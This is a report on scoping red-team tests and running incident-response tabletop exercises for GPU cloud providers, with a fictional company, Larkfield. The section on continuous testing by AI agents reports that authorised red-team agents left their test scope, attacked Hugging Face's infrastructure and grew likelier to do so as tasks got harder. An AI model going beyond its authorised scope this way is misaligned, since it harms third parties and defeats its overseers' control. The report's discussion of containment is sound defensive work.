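AI developers face less detailed demands. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. It asks them to name the kinds of attacker their security should withstand and lists red teaming as one way to check whether it does. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends red teaming by outside specialists who realistically imitate such attackers.

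Both documents mainly address the theft of a developer's own model. A developer could take them seriously and still never test whether one tenant can read another's files. The fictional service doesn't develop advanced models, so the code wouldn't apply to it.

The Commission's rules for banks are a better template, although they don't mention GPUs. They cover who manages the test, what the testers may not do, how to suspend the test and what each side must report. The service can borrow these parts without adopting the whole procedure, which involves a public authority at every stage.

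### The scope, clause by clause

The service appoints a control team, a small group that manages the test. No one else on the staff knows about it, including the blue team, the engineers who defend the clusters. The Commission insists on this secrecy because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual.

> **Clause 1: Assets.** The team may attack the control planes of clusters 7 and 12, the image registry, GPU nodes 41 and 42, and test tenants A, B and C. Everything else is out of scope, even if the team can reach it.

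The last sentence matters because a successful attack leads testers to systems that nobody listed. The service should also enforce the list with a firewall around the testers' machines, so that a typo doesn't become an attack on another company.

The Commission's version of this document lists every important function, including those left out of scope, with the reason for each choice. The service might exclude its fast internal network because it can't yet test that network without slowing customers' training jobs. If it writes that down, next year's managers will know the network is untested, whereas otherwise they may assume it passed.

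The team attacks from test tenant A. Tenant B uses the same cluster as A, and tenant C uses another. The service should create all three through its ordinary sign-up page with its ordinary settings, because specially prepared accounts might be better protected than real ones. Each place that holds the tenants' data gets a different marker, so the team can tell whether a marker it obtains came from, say, B's storage or B's GPU memory. The markers are long and random so that searching the service's logs for one won't return anyone else's files.

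> **Clause 2: Starting positions.** The team starts from each of three positions separately: as test tenant A, with the rights of an on-call engineer for cluster 7, and with the account of a build job that uploads images for tenant A.

The second and third positions assume that an attacker has already stolen something. This saves the weeks a team might spend trying to trick an engineer into giving up a password. It also lets the team test what happens when someone is eventually tricked, which staff training can't show.

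The service issues a new credential for the test instead of handing over a real engineer's. It should have an expiry date and exactly the rights of an on-call engineer. Whoever creates it should resist the temptation to remove a few embarrassing permissions first, because the test is supposed to find them.

> **Clause 3: Objectives.** The team tries to reach the objective set for each target below.

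| Target | Starting position | Objective | What a real attacker would damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Engineer's credential for cluster 7 | Take test tenant C's model offline in cluster 12 | Availability |
| Registry | Build account for tenant A | Make test tenant B run a harmless marked image | Integrity |
| GPU node | Ordinary account of tenant A | Read the marker in B's model weights on node 41 | Confidentiality |

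This scope has three scenarios because the Commission requires at least three. The threat report they are based on must cover availability, integrity and confidentiality. At most one scenario may rest on a speculative threat instead of intelligence about real attackers. All three here have a precedent in the 2024 research or the July 2026 incidents.

An engineer on call for cluster 7 is allowed to stop models there, so an attack on tenant B's model would prove nothing. Tenant C is in cluster 12, where the credential shouldn't work. If the service has given every engineer rights over every cluster, the team will succeed within minutes, and the time it takes anyone to notice will be the more interesting result.

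The marked image should run B's usual program and write one line to B's log. The team may upload it only under a name that belongs to B. If the build account can also replace a base image that every customer uses, the team reports that permission but must not use it, because real customers would download the replacement.

For the duration of the test, the service moves all customers' jobs off nodes 41 and 42 and cuts the nodes off from customers' storage, but otherwise leaves them configured like the other nodes. If the red team hasn't escaped its container after five days, the control team gives it control of node 41. The Commission calls this kind of help a "leg-up".

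Leg-ups let a test cover much more of an attack. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the team has a 50% chance of completing each one in the time available. Without help, it reaches the third stage in only 25% of tests, and the last boundary goes untested in the rest. With a leg-up after each failure, it can attempt every stage. The report must then list where the team had help, so that readers don't mistake the result for a complete attack from an ordinary account.

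> **Clause 4: Limits.** The team may not open, copy or change real customers' data, interrupt their jobs, replace an image they use, or attempt anything that could damage hardware. If a credential would allow such a step, the team records the permission but does not use it.

The engineer's credential may well give access to the hospitals' letters, and dummy accounts cannot prevent that. The team therefore needs a way to prove access without using it. Kubernetes can check whether an account has permission for an action without carrying the action out. Microsoft similarly lets researchers prove that they have administrator access to a database but does not let them use it to run further commands.

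The Commission also prohibits testers from destroying equipment, making uncontrolled changes, deliberately interrupting critical services, adding systems to the scope without permission and disclosing the results. The service should reconsider the ban on disclosure in its contract, because somebody has to tell the manufacturer if the team finds a flaw in a product that other operators use. The contract should say who will do this and how soon.

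> **Clause 5: Stop conditions.** The red team stops testing and phones the control team if it sees a real customer's data, if a customer's job slows or fails, if one of its programs leaves the listed systems, or if it finds signs of another intruder. The credentials issued for the test expire at 18:00 on the last day.

The leader of the control team can suspend the test at any time, so the service needs a deputy to cover nights and holidays. Suspending the test only helps if the testers' programs stop. The Commission's list of technical safeguards includes kill switches for scope and date, so that a forgotten program can't keep running outside the agreed systems or after the test ends.

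A real intruder might arrive during the test, and staff who suspect an exercise could ignore the alarm, much as OpenAI's responders let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. The service's engineers should treat every alert as real. Only the control team may call an alert a test, after matching the action that triggered it to an entry in the testers' log. If no entry matches, the test stops and the investigation continues.

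The control team also has to step in if the response becomes more dangerous than the attack. An engineer who believes that cluster 12 is under attack might reasonably decide to shut it down while real customers are using it. The control team should let the engineer reach that decision, record the time, and then reveal the test before anyone shuts the cluster down.

> **Clause 6: Evidence.** The team records the time, source and result of every attempt, including failures, and stores these records on a system outside the clusters. Within four weeks of the end of the exercise, it reports which objectives it reached, how it reached them, and what help it had.

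The Commission set the four-week limit. It gives the blue team up to ten weeks after the test ends to write its own report. For each step of the attack, the blue team lists what it detected and attaches the log entries. This prevents people from wrongly remembering that they had suspected something all along. Both teams then replay the attack together within the same ten weeks.

> **Clause 7: Clean-up.** The team removes its programs and accounts and securely deletes the credentials it obtained. The service wipes nodes 41 and 42, deletes the marked image from the registry and every machine that stored it, and replaces all keys the team could have read.

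A backup made during the test may contain the testers' tools, and restoring it later would bring them back. The Commission requires testers to provide procedures for this. Someone outside the testing team should also try the old credentials before customers' jobs return to the nodes.

The service planned a three-week test, but the Commission requires at least 12 weeks of active testing for banks, so a test this short wouldn't satisfy the bank's legal duty. Three weeks may also be too short for attackers to work slowly enough to avoid attention. Starting from stolen credentials saves some of that time, but the service should still be cautious about claiming that its staff would catch a patient intruder.

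### Four measures

If managers want to compare this year's test with next year's, they have to define the measures before it begins.

- **Objective reached** is yes or no for each objective, with any leg-ups stated. If the answer is no, the team names the last boundary it crossed.
- **Time to detect** runs from the team's first unauthorised action to the moment when a member of staff recognises it as suspicious. An alert that nobody has read doesn't count.
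- **Time to contain** runs from detection until none of the team's access works. The team confirms this by trying again.
- **Tenants reachable** is the number of customers whose data or jobs the team's access would have let it read or change, whether or not it did.

Suppose the team first uses the engineer's credential outside its proper cluster at 10:00. An alert appears at 10:20, and the team takes tenant C's model offline at 11:10. An engineer first reads the alert at 13:05. She revokes the credential at 13:45 and closes the incident. By then, the team has created a second account, which keeps working until someone finds it at 15:30.

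The time to detect is 3 hours 5 minutes, although the monitoring software needed only 20 minutes. The time to contain is 2 hours 25 minutes, although the engineer would have said 40 minutes. The main problem, which neither number shows by itself, is that the team reached its objective almost two hours before anybody looked. Paging an engineer at 10:20 might have helped, but buying faster monitoring software wouldn't help much.

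An average detection time can hide failures because it leaves out attacks that staff never detected. If staff detect one attack after one hour and another after three, but never notice a third, the average is two hours. The report should state that staff missed one of the three attacks and how long it went unnoticed before the test ended.

The number of reachable tenants is the hardest to measure safely. The team can prove access to a test tenant, then use permission checks to count the real customers the same credential could reach. In the example, the credential might reach 22 of the service's 31 customers. The count has to include older customers, whose accounts may have settings that new test tenants don't. It may still be too low if customers' stored keys open systems elsewhere, as they did at SAP.

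The number of customers a red team can reach can improve even when the other measures don't. If engineers give each cluster its own credential, and the next team again achieves its objective in an hour but can reach three customers instead of 22, the service has become much safer.

### Continuous testing by AI agents

A yearly test provides little assurance about a setting that someone changes the following week. If a gap opens on a random day and the next test is certain to find it, the gap stays open for an average of six months with yearly tests and three and a half days with weekly ones. No company could afford a human red team every week, so operators are interested in having AI agents do the work.

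OpenAI announced such a plan after the July incident. It is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test its research environments, including individual programs, the services that support them, and how those services are configured. People in its existing security and red-team processes are running the first assessments, and the company wants to move towards continuous red teaming by more autonomous agents. It is also adding automated probes that check whether controls still work.

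The same incident shows why this is dangerous on live systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an authorised test, and they went outside it when they couldn't solve their tasks.

A red-team agent could easily end up in the same situation if the cluster is so well protected that the way in it was told to find doesn't exist. OpenAI found that its agents could become more likely to take part in the unauthorised message board and the Hugging Face attacks as tasks got harder and the agents reasoned more. Some training had rewarded models for probing systems outside their task. An agent working without a time limit against a secure target therefore combines several of the conditions that led to the July incidents, and stronger defences make this problem worse.

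In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for its commercial coding product could cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. But even small risks add up over many runs. If 5% of unrestrained runs would attack something outside the scope, and the precautions reduce this to 0.05%, a service with 200 runs a day would still average one such attack every ten days.

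The service could instead let agents explore a replica of a cluster that contains only test tenants and has no connection to production or the outside. The firewall, rather than the agent's instructions, should enforce the scope. Each run should have a time limit and no way to leave files for the next. The operator should accept "no path found" as a good answer and give no credit for results obtained outside the scope.

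A replica never matches production exactly, so a clean result on the replica doesn't show that the live clusters are secure. When an agent finds an attack path in the replica, an engineer can turn it into a short, fixed check, such as whether tenant A can read one marker belonging to tenant B. The service can run this check on the live system every night because someone has reviewed the check and it does the same thing each time. This tests the live system often without letting an agent choose what to attack there.

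This arrangement could miss paths that an agent on the live system might find, because fixed checks find only those that someone has already discovered. Human testers can look for undiscovered paths under the full scope, perhaps with help from agents whose actions they approve one at a time. DORA's detailed rules also suggest using human testers for banks, since they call for testers with years of experience, references and insurance.

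If the service rents machines, it also has to confirm that its provider allows continuous tests. Microsoft, for example, forbids automated tests that generate significant traffic. If permitted tests set off forty alerts every night, engineers will soon learn to ignore the alerts. The monitoring system can match each expected alert to its test and page someone when an expected alert is missing or an alert matches no test.

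## A tabletop exercise worked through

Larkfield is a fictional company that rents GPUs to 60 tenants, including hospitals. It has 200 nodes with eight GPUs each, split among three clusters (A, B and C), and one registry that supplies container images to all three. Several tenants' containers often share a node. Larkfield's three-hour exercise covers a Saturday on which an intruder alters an image, takes over a GPU node and obtains a credential that works on every cluster. Agents did each of these things at OpenAI or Hugging Face in July 2026.

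### Players, timetable and authority

Six members of staff play:

- the **incident lead**, a security manager who runs the response
- the **platform engineer** on call for the clusters and nodes
- the **registry engineer**, who maintains the registry and the programs that build images
- the **head of operations**, who answers for customers' downtime
- the **customer manager**, who speaks to tenants
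- the **lawyer**

A facilitator presents the injects and plays everyone else, including the hospitals' IT manager. A data collector writes down each decision, who made it and what evidence they used.

Grance and colleagues say a tabletop exercise usually lasts two to eight hours, or two to four for senior managers. They recommend that managers and engineers hold separate exercises first and then a combined one, because their responsibilities differ. Larkfield needs the combined kind, since most of its injects depend on whether an engineer is allowed to act before a manager answers the phone.

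The same guide recommends a short scenario, because players who get a long one tend to look for flaws in it. Larkfield's players receive half a page about the company and nothing about the attack. If an engineer objects that the attack couldn't work, the facilitator notes the objection for later and asks everyone to assume it worked.

The briefing starts at 13:00 and takes ten minutes. There is a ten-minute break at 14:20, and the last half hour is for the debrief.

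| Exercise time | Fictional time (Saturday) | Decision | Who may take it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:10 | 04:00 | Block an altered image, and stop the jobs that run it? | Platform engineer for the block, incident lead for the jobs | Image fingerprints, registry downloads, which jobs ran on which nodes |
| 13:45 | 06:30 | Take one node out of service, or all 50 that ran the image? | Platform engineer for one node, head of operations for 50 | Host alerts, jobs on each node, spare capacity |
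| 14:30 | 08:30 | Revoke a credential that Larkfield's own tools depend on? | Incident lead | What uses the credential, and what it did in each cluster |
| 15:05 | 12:00 | What to tell a tenant who asks whether its model was taken? | Incident lead and lawyer approve, customer manager speaks | Outgoing traffic, storage access, size and format of the model |

Another provider could assign these powers differently. NIST's current guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), notes that senior leaders may hold the authority to shut down critical services. It adds that an incident policy usually names the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. Larkfield's plan also gives the decision to the incident lead if the head of operations doesn't answer within 15 minutes.

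### 13:10, an altered image

> **The platform engineer gets an automated phone call.** The fingerprint of the shared training image in the registry doesn't match the one recorded after its build. The image changed at 02:00.

The facilitator hands this card only to the platform engineer, and the others learn of it only when the engineer tells them. Grance and colleagues advise writing down the time, sender, recipient, means of delivery and exact text of every inject in a functional exercise. This is useful in a tabletop too, because whoever writes the inject has to work out who would hear the news first in a real incident.

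The facilitator knows that an intruder used a build account with excessive rights to replace the image. The players have to work out who is affected, and they get a record's contents only if they ask for it. If they ask for the registry's download log, they learn that 14 tenants have downloaded the altered image. If they also ask for the scheduler's records, they learn that those tenants' jobs ran on 50 nodes in clusters A and B, and that nine other tenants had jobs on the same nodes.

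So 14 + 9 = 23 tenants may need notice, more than a third of Larkfield's customers. The 14 ran the intruder's code with access to their own data and credentials, so Larkfield should tell them now. The other nine are at risk only if that code escaped its container, and at 04:00 nobody knows whether it did. Staff have to count each tenant once. A tenant that downloaded the image and shared a node with another affected tenant belongs only to the 14, and adding up the tenants on all 50 nodes would give a much larger number.

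A good answer starts by blocking the image by its fingerprint so that no new job can run it. The registry engineer keeps a copy for investigators and checks the backup before restoring it, since the intruder may have altered the backup too. The incident lead decides what to do about jobs already running the image. Stopping them could lose hours of training done since their last save. Cutting their network access stops them from sending data out but may make them fail.

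A player who wants to delete the image from the registry and close the incident has missed the copies on 50 nodes. The facilitator can let that answer stand until the next inject.

### 13:45, a compromised GPU node

> **Message from the host monitor to the security team.** Node 87 in cluster B is running a program that doesn't belong to any container. Five tenants have jobs on the node, including the hospitals. Doctors are using the hospitals' model today.

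The platform engineer should disconnect node 87 at once. The harder decision is what to do with the other 49 nodes that ran the image, none of which has triggered an alarm. Larkfield could drain them, meaning they would accept no new jobs and their current jobs would finish or move elsewhere.

Draining all 50 nodes for a day loses 50 × 8 × 24 = 9,600 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $28,800.

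| Nodes out of service for one day | GPU-hours | Lost rent at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Node 87 only | 192 | $576 |
| All 50 that ran the image | 9,600 | $28,800 |
| All 200 | 38,400 | $115,200 |

Draining the extra 49 nodes costs about $28,200. If the players think there is a 10% chance that the intruder controls at least one of them, draining them is worth the money when a further day of undetected access would cost Larkfield and its tenants more than about $282,000. With patient records and dozens of customers' models on those machines, it could easily cost more. The head of operations may disagree about the 10%, but arguing about a number is more useful than arguing about whether security staff are overreacting.

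Besides losing rent, Larkfield would have to delay some jobs if its nodes are normally 80% busy. At that level they carry 160 nodes' worth of work, and only 150 nodes would remain, so jobs needing a total of ten nodes, or 80 GPUs, would have to wait. The customer manager should be able to list the tenants who can't wait. The hospitals should be near the top, and someone has to find their model a clean node.

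Draining a node before blocking the altered image can also spread the image, because the scheduler restarts the node's jobs elsewhere and may bring the image with them. If the players didn't block the image in the first inject, the facilitator now tells them that it has reached three clean nodes.

Someone may suggest leaving node 87 connected for a while to see what the intruder does. Nelson and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a thorough investigation and a quick recovery, but they warn that the delay can be dangerous and that the response team should talk to the legal department first. The case for watching is especially weak on a shared node, because five tenants would bear the risk and none has agreed to it.

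A good answer also includes how long the drain will last. Nelson and colleagues distinguish emergency workarounds that staff must remove within hours, temporary ones that last up to two weeks, and permanent fixes. "Until it's safe" fits none of these. The customer manager can tell people a specific end time, such as "until Sunday at 07:00, unless we find a second compromised node."

### 14:30, a credential valid on every cluster

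> **The monitoring team phones the incident lead.** "At 08:20, a machine outside our network used the management tool's credential to list the nodes in cluster C. The same credential works in clusters A and B."

The intruder copied the credential from node 87 before the platform engineer disconnected the node. Nothing in cluster C had run the altered image, so players who thought the incident was confined to 50 nodes now have to start again.

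Revoking the credential stops Larkfield's own management tool in all three clusters. Jobs that are already running should continue, but staff can't release updates with the tool, and its automatic repairs stop. The registry engineer will probably ask for time to issue a replacement first. The incident lead should refuse, because the intruder is using the credential now and Larkfield can tolerate a few hours without the tool. When staff replace the credential, they should give each cluster a separate one.

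They also need to find and remove any account or program that the intruder created with the old credential. Nelson and colleagues consider the size of an incident one of the hardest things to determine, and warn that a superficial search of other possible targets can let an incident continue unnoticed indefinitely.

The number of tenants who may need notice rises from 23 to as many as 60. Larkfield can lower it only if it has logs of how the credential was used in each cluster, stored where the credential couldn't be used to change them. If cluster C's log shows that the intruder only listed the nodes, tenants there may need only a short warning. If the log is missing, Larkfield has to treat those tenants as exposed.

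This is a good point to ask whether the response is fast enough. Larkfield's plan allows seven hours from the alert to containment. In the facilitator's story, the intruder takes 13 hours to get from the first foothold to control of machines in all three clusters, about as long as OpenAI's agents took at Hugging Face.

- The intruder starts at 02:00 on Saturday and would finish at 15:00.
- The alert goes out at 04:00. If someone acts on it immediately, containment comes at 11:00, with four hours to spare.
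- The latest time at which someone can start is 08:00.
- If the alert waits in an inbox until Monday at 09:00, containment comes at 16:00 that day, 49 hours after the intruder has control of machines in every cluster.

In the Monday case, halving the response time to three and a half hours would not be enough, but a phone call on Saturday morning would. The facilitator should therefore ask what would have happened if the 04:00 alert had been an email. Somebody should check which alerts ring a phone before the debrief.

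Larkfield shouldn't rely much on the four spare hours. The 13-hour figure comes from one incident, and the next intruder may be faster. It also measures how long the intruder took to spread, and an intruder can steal credentials or data from the first machine within minutes.

### 15:05, a tenant asks whether its model was taken

> **The hospitals' IT manager phones the customer manager.** "Our doctors lost the model for an hour this morning, and someone online claims to be selling medical models from Larkfield. Was ours taken?"

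The players know that the hospitals' model was on node 87. The facilitator gives them two more facts if they ask for the right records. The host log shows that the intruder controlled the node from 05:10 until the platform engineer disconnected it at 06:40. The network log shows that the node sent 2 GB to an unfamiliar address in that time.

The model's seven billion parameters take up 14 GB at two bytes each, so the intruder can't have sent a full copy in that format over that connection. Players still can't tell the hospitals that their model is safe, because many fine-tuned models consist of a public base model and an adapter, a much smaller file that contains only the changes. A 200 MB adapter would easily fit into 2 GB, and so would a great many discharge letters. The intruder could also have used the hospitals' storage key from another machine, which would leave no trace in node 87's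 traffic but might appear in the storage log.

The players then write their reply. A good one would be something like this:

> An intruder controlled the machine that ran your model from 05:10 to 06:40 today and could have read the model and any letters on that machine. We don't know yet whether they copied either. Some data left the machine, too little for a full copy of the model but enough for your adapter or for letters. Please replace the storage key your job uses. We're checking the storage logs and will call you at 18:00, whether or not we have an answer.

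The reply separates what the intruder could have done from what Larkfield knows the intruder did, and it gives the hospitals something to do. It doesn't name other tenants. It also doesn't say "we have no evidence that your model was taken", because that would be true but misleading while nobody has looked at the storage logs.

Lawyers are often nervous about messages like this, so the exercise should let Larkfield's lawyer object. If she wants to remove the sentence about the 2 GB, the incident lead should ask what the hospitals would do differently if they knew about it. They might switch the model off or warn their data protection officer this afternoon instead of on Monday.

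The facilitator then points out that 22 other tenants are waiting for a call. At 15 minutes each, one person would need almost six hours to speak to all 23. Three people could do it in under two hours if they have phone numbers that someone answers on a Saturday.

### Reporting deadlines for the provider and its tenants

A phone call doesn't replace formal notice. Suppose Larkfield and the hospitals are in the European Union. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospitals are controllers, because they decide what happens to patients' data, and Larkfield is a processor, because it handles the data for them. Larkfield has to tell the hospitals, and the hospitals have to tell the data protection authority and, if the risk is high, the patients.

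Larkfield may have legal duties of its own. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers many cloud providers. DORA, which governs red-team tests at banks, also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. HIPAA protects health data in the United States.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline in the law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Larkfield, to the hospitals | Without undue delay, with no fixed number of hours |
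| GDPR | The hospitals, to the authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| NIS2 | Larkfield, to the national authority, if the incident is significant | Early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, a final report a month after that notice |
| DORA | A bank that rents from Larkfield, if the incident is major | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
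| HIPAA | A provider to an American hospital, and the hospital to its patients | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovery |

Amendments may have changed these periods by late 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 and to require a report only when the risk to people is high. NIS2 is a directive, so the details also depend on national law. Larkfield's lawyer should confirm every row before the exercise and bring the current version. Nelson and colleagues warn that new reporting rules appear often, and they recommend procedures that specify who must report what, to whom and when.

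The different starting points cause more confusion than the number of hours. European data protection authorities generally consider a controller aware once its processor has informed it. If Larkfield tells the hospitals at noon on Saturday, their 72 hours end at noon on Tuesday, but if it waits until noon on Monday, they have until noon on Thursday. The hospitals would meet their deadline either way, but if Larkfield waited, patients might learn of the theft two days later, and Larkfield would have to justify the delay.

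Under NIS2, Larkfield must itself send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. If it becomes aware when the host monitor reports node 87 at 06:30 on Saturday, the warning is due by 06:30 on Sunday. The facilitator should ask who will send it, from which account, and whether that person has ever logged in to the reporting website.

The lawyer also has to decide whether the theft of the model alone would count as a breach of personal data. It could, even if the discharge letters themselves are safe, because a model trained on them may repeat patients' details. The contract may also set a shorter deadline than the law. According to Nelson and colleagues, it should state what the provider may decide by itself and what the provider may tell other customers about an incident.

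### Scoring and follow-up

Grance and colleagues tell organisers to write the evaluation criteria before the exercise and base them on its objectives, so that the data collector knows what to record. They don't prescribe a scoring system. Larkfield uses three yes-or-no criteria for each of the four injects:

- Did the players reach a decision in the time available?
- Did the person whom the plan authorises take it?
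- Did someone name the records it depended on, and show where they are?

Under the third criterion, the engineer gets no credit for saying "The scheduler keeps that" unless they can open the record during the exercise or in the following hour.

The maximum is 12 points, but the pattern of misses is more informative than the total. Suppose Larkfield scores nine and all three misses are for records. More training for the incident lead wouldn't help, because the decisions were sound but the logs were missing. A company that scored nine with three misses for authority would have to rewrite a page of its plan, which takes very little work. This year's total also isn't comparable with next year's if the injects are different.

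The debrief follows while everyone is still in the room. The guide suggests asking the players what they did well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need to change. The data collector should speak last, because people are less likely to mention what confused them once they have heard the official version.

In CISA's (2023) handbook for exercise planners, the organisers follow up by drafting an after-action report with an improvement plan, discussing it at a meeting, then finalising and distributing it. Some findings shouldn't wait for the final report. Nelson and colleagues argue that organisations should often share lessons from real incidents as soon as they identify them, and the same makes sense for an exercise. If the players discover at 15:00 that weekend alerts go to an unread inbox, somebody should change the setting that afternoon.

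Each item in the improvement plan needs one owner, a date and a way to check the result. "Improve logging" has none of these and could be rewritten as "By the end of next month, the registry engineer sends the download log to a system that registry administrators can't change, and the platform engineer uses it to trace an image."

### Whether tabletops improve the response

NIST's 2025 guide gives exercises its highest priority as a source of improvements and refers readers to the 2006 guide for instructions. Neither recommendation shows that exercises work. Researchers can rarely test this, because they would have to compare how people who have done an exercise and people who haven't handle a real incident.

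One of the few such comparisons comes from medicine. On 22 March 2017, 108 health service staff in Manchester, mainly commanders, attended Exercise Elsa, a tabletop about an attack with hundreds of casualties. A week later, Exercise Socrates tested the response to a similar attack in real time, and hospitals had to receive and treat simulated patients. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 people who had responded to that year's terrorist attacks, 79 of them to the Manchester bombing.

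Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than those who had not (an average rating of 3.61 against 3.06). But the two groups rated their own performance on the day almost the same (4.06 against 3.94, a difference chance could easily explain). Staff who had taken part were also no more likely to say their role had been clear.

Socrates seems to have been more useful than the tabletop. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had attended the tabletop said the same of it, and three of those five had also attended Socrates.

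This is weak evidence against tabletops. With 13 people, the 95% interval for the share who found it useful runs from about 14% to 68%. Commanders and hospital staff may also need different things from an exercise, and the tabletop helped introduce the plan that Socrates then tested. Skryabina and colleagues call their results "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. That seems too strong for a survey of people judging their own performance, although the interviews describe specific changes. One doctor said he had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries and that this changed his decisions on the night.

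Other research on tabletops measures less than the Manchester study did. In *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) found 13 studies of tabletops for ambulance services and others who treat casualties before they reach hospital. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise and ten measured what they learned. Only two looked at behaviour afterwards, and three at results for the organisation. The Manchester study is in both of these last groups, although the live exercise accounts for most of its favourable answers.

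Individual studies follow the same pattern. In *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*, nurses scored higher on a knowledge test after the exercise. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* found that participants felt readier to manage an outbreak, but did not check whether they later acted differently. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) evaluated 31 exercises with American health departments, using material that included participants' self-assessments and after-action reports.

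Security exercises may not be much better documented. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the academic literature for teachers of computing, particularly cybersecurity, and found that most of the exercises follow a fixed sequence of events and don't systematically collect data on what participants learn. Larkfield's injects also come in a fixed order, though the players' choices change some of what the facilitator tells them.

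Tabletops therefore probably teach people the plan and make them feel better prepared, but it is unclear how much they improve the response. The Larkfield exercise takes eight people three hours, or 24 person-hours plus preparation. That time is justified if the exercise uncovers one unread inbox, but a company shouldn't count a completed tabletop as evidence that it could contain an intruder in seven hours.

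### A functional drill

Critics of tabletop exercises say that they test only what participants say they would do. In Larkfield's exercise, the platform engineer can earn a point by saying "we'd revoke the credential," even if revoking it would take hours or wouldn't work at all.

A short functional drill can check this. According to Grance and colleagues, functional exercises normally take several hours to several days and are best held after a tabletop. Larkfield doesn't need a full exercise to test two actions that its seven-hour plan depends on. It can test both in a morning the following week.

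**Revoking a credential.** The organisers create a dummy credential that all three clusters accept but that can read only one marked entry in each. They ask the platform engineer to revoke it everywhere. A colleague tries the credential on each cluster every minute, and the clock stops when the last cluster rejects it. Perhaps A and B reject it within four minutes, while C keeps accepting it for an hour because it is set to accept credentials until they expire.

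**Tracing an image.** Test tenants run a harmless marked image on 12 nodes, and the organisers then wipe one. The registry engineer gets the image's fingerprint and has to list every node that ran it and every tenant with a job on those nodes at the time. The organisers compare her list with their own. If she finds only 11 nodes, Larkfield probably keeps no record of what a wiped node ran, and its count of 23 tenants could have been too low.

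The measured times can replace the guesses in the plan. Larkfield's seven hours consist of half an hour to confirm the alert, one hour to trace the image, an hour and a half to isolate the nodes, two hours to replace the credential and two hours to check that the intruder's access no longer works. If tracing an image turns out to take four hours instead of one, containment moves from 11:00 to 14:00, an hour before the intruder would control machines in all three clusters. If replacing the credential also takes an hour and a half longer than planned, containment comes at 15:30, half an hour too late.

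The drill is still easier than a real revocation. Staff know that it is coming, it takes place in working hours, and nothing breaks when they revoke a dummy credential. The management tool's real credential may be written into scripts that nobody remembers, and an engineer would hesitate to revoke it at 08:30 on a Saturday for fear of breaking them. Larkfield's staff can test this on a replica of one cluster by revoking a copy of the real credential and listing everything that stops working. They should do this before the next exercise, so that the incident lead can tell the players what revoking the credential would break.
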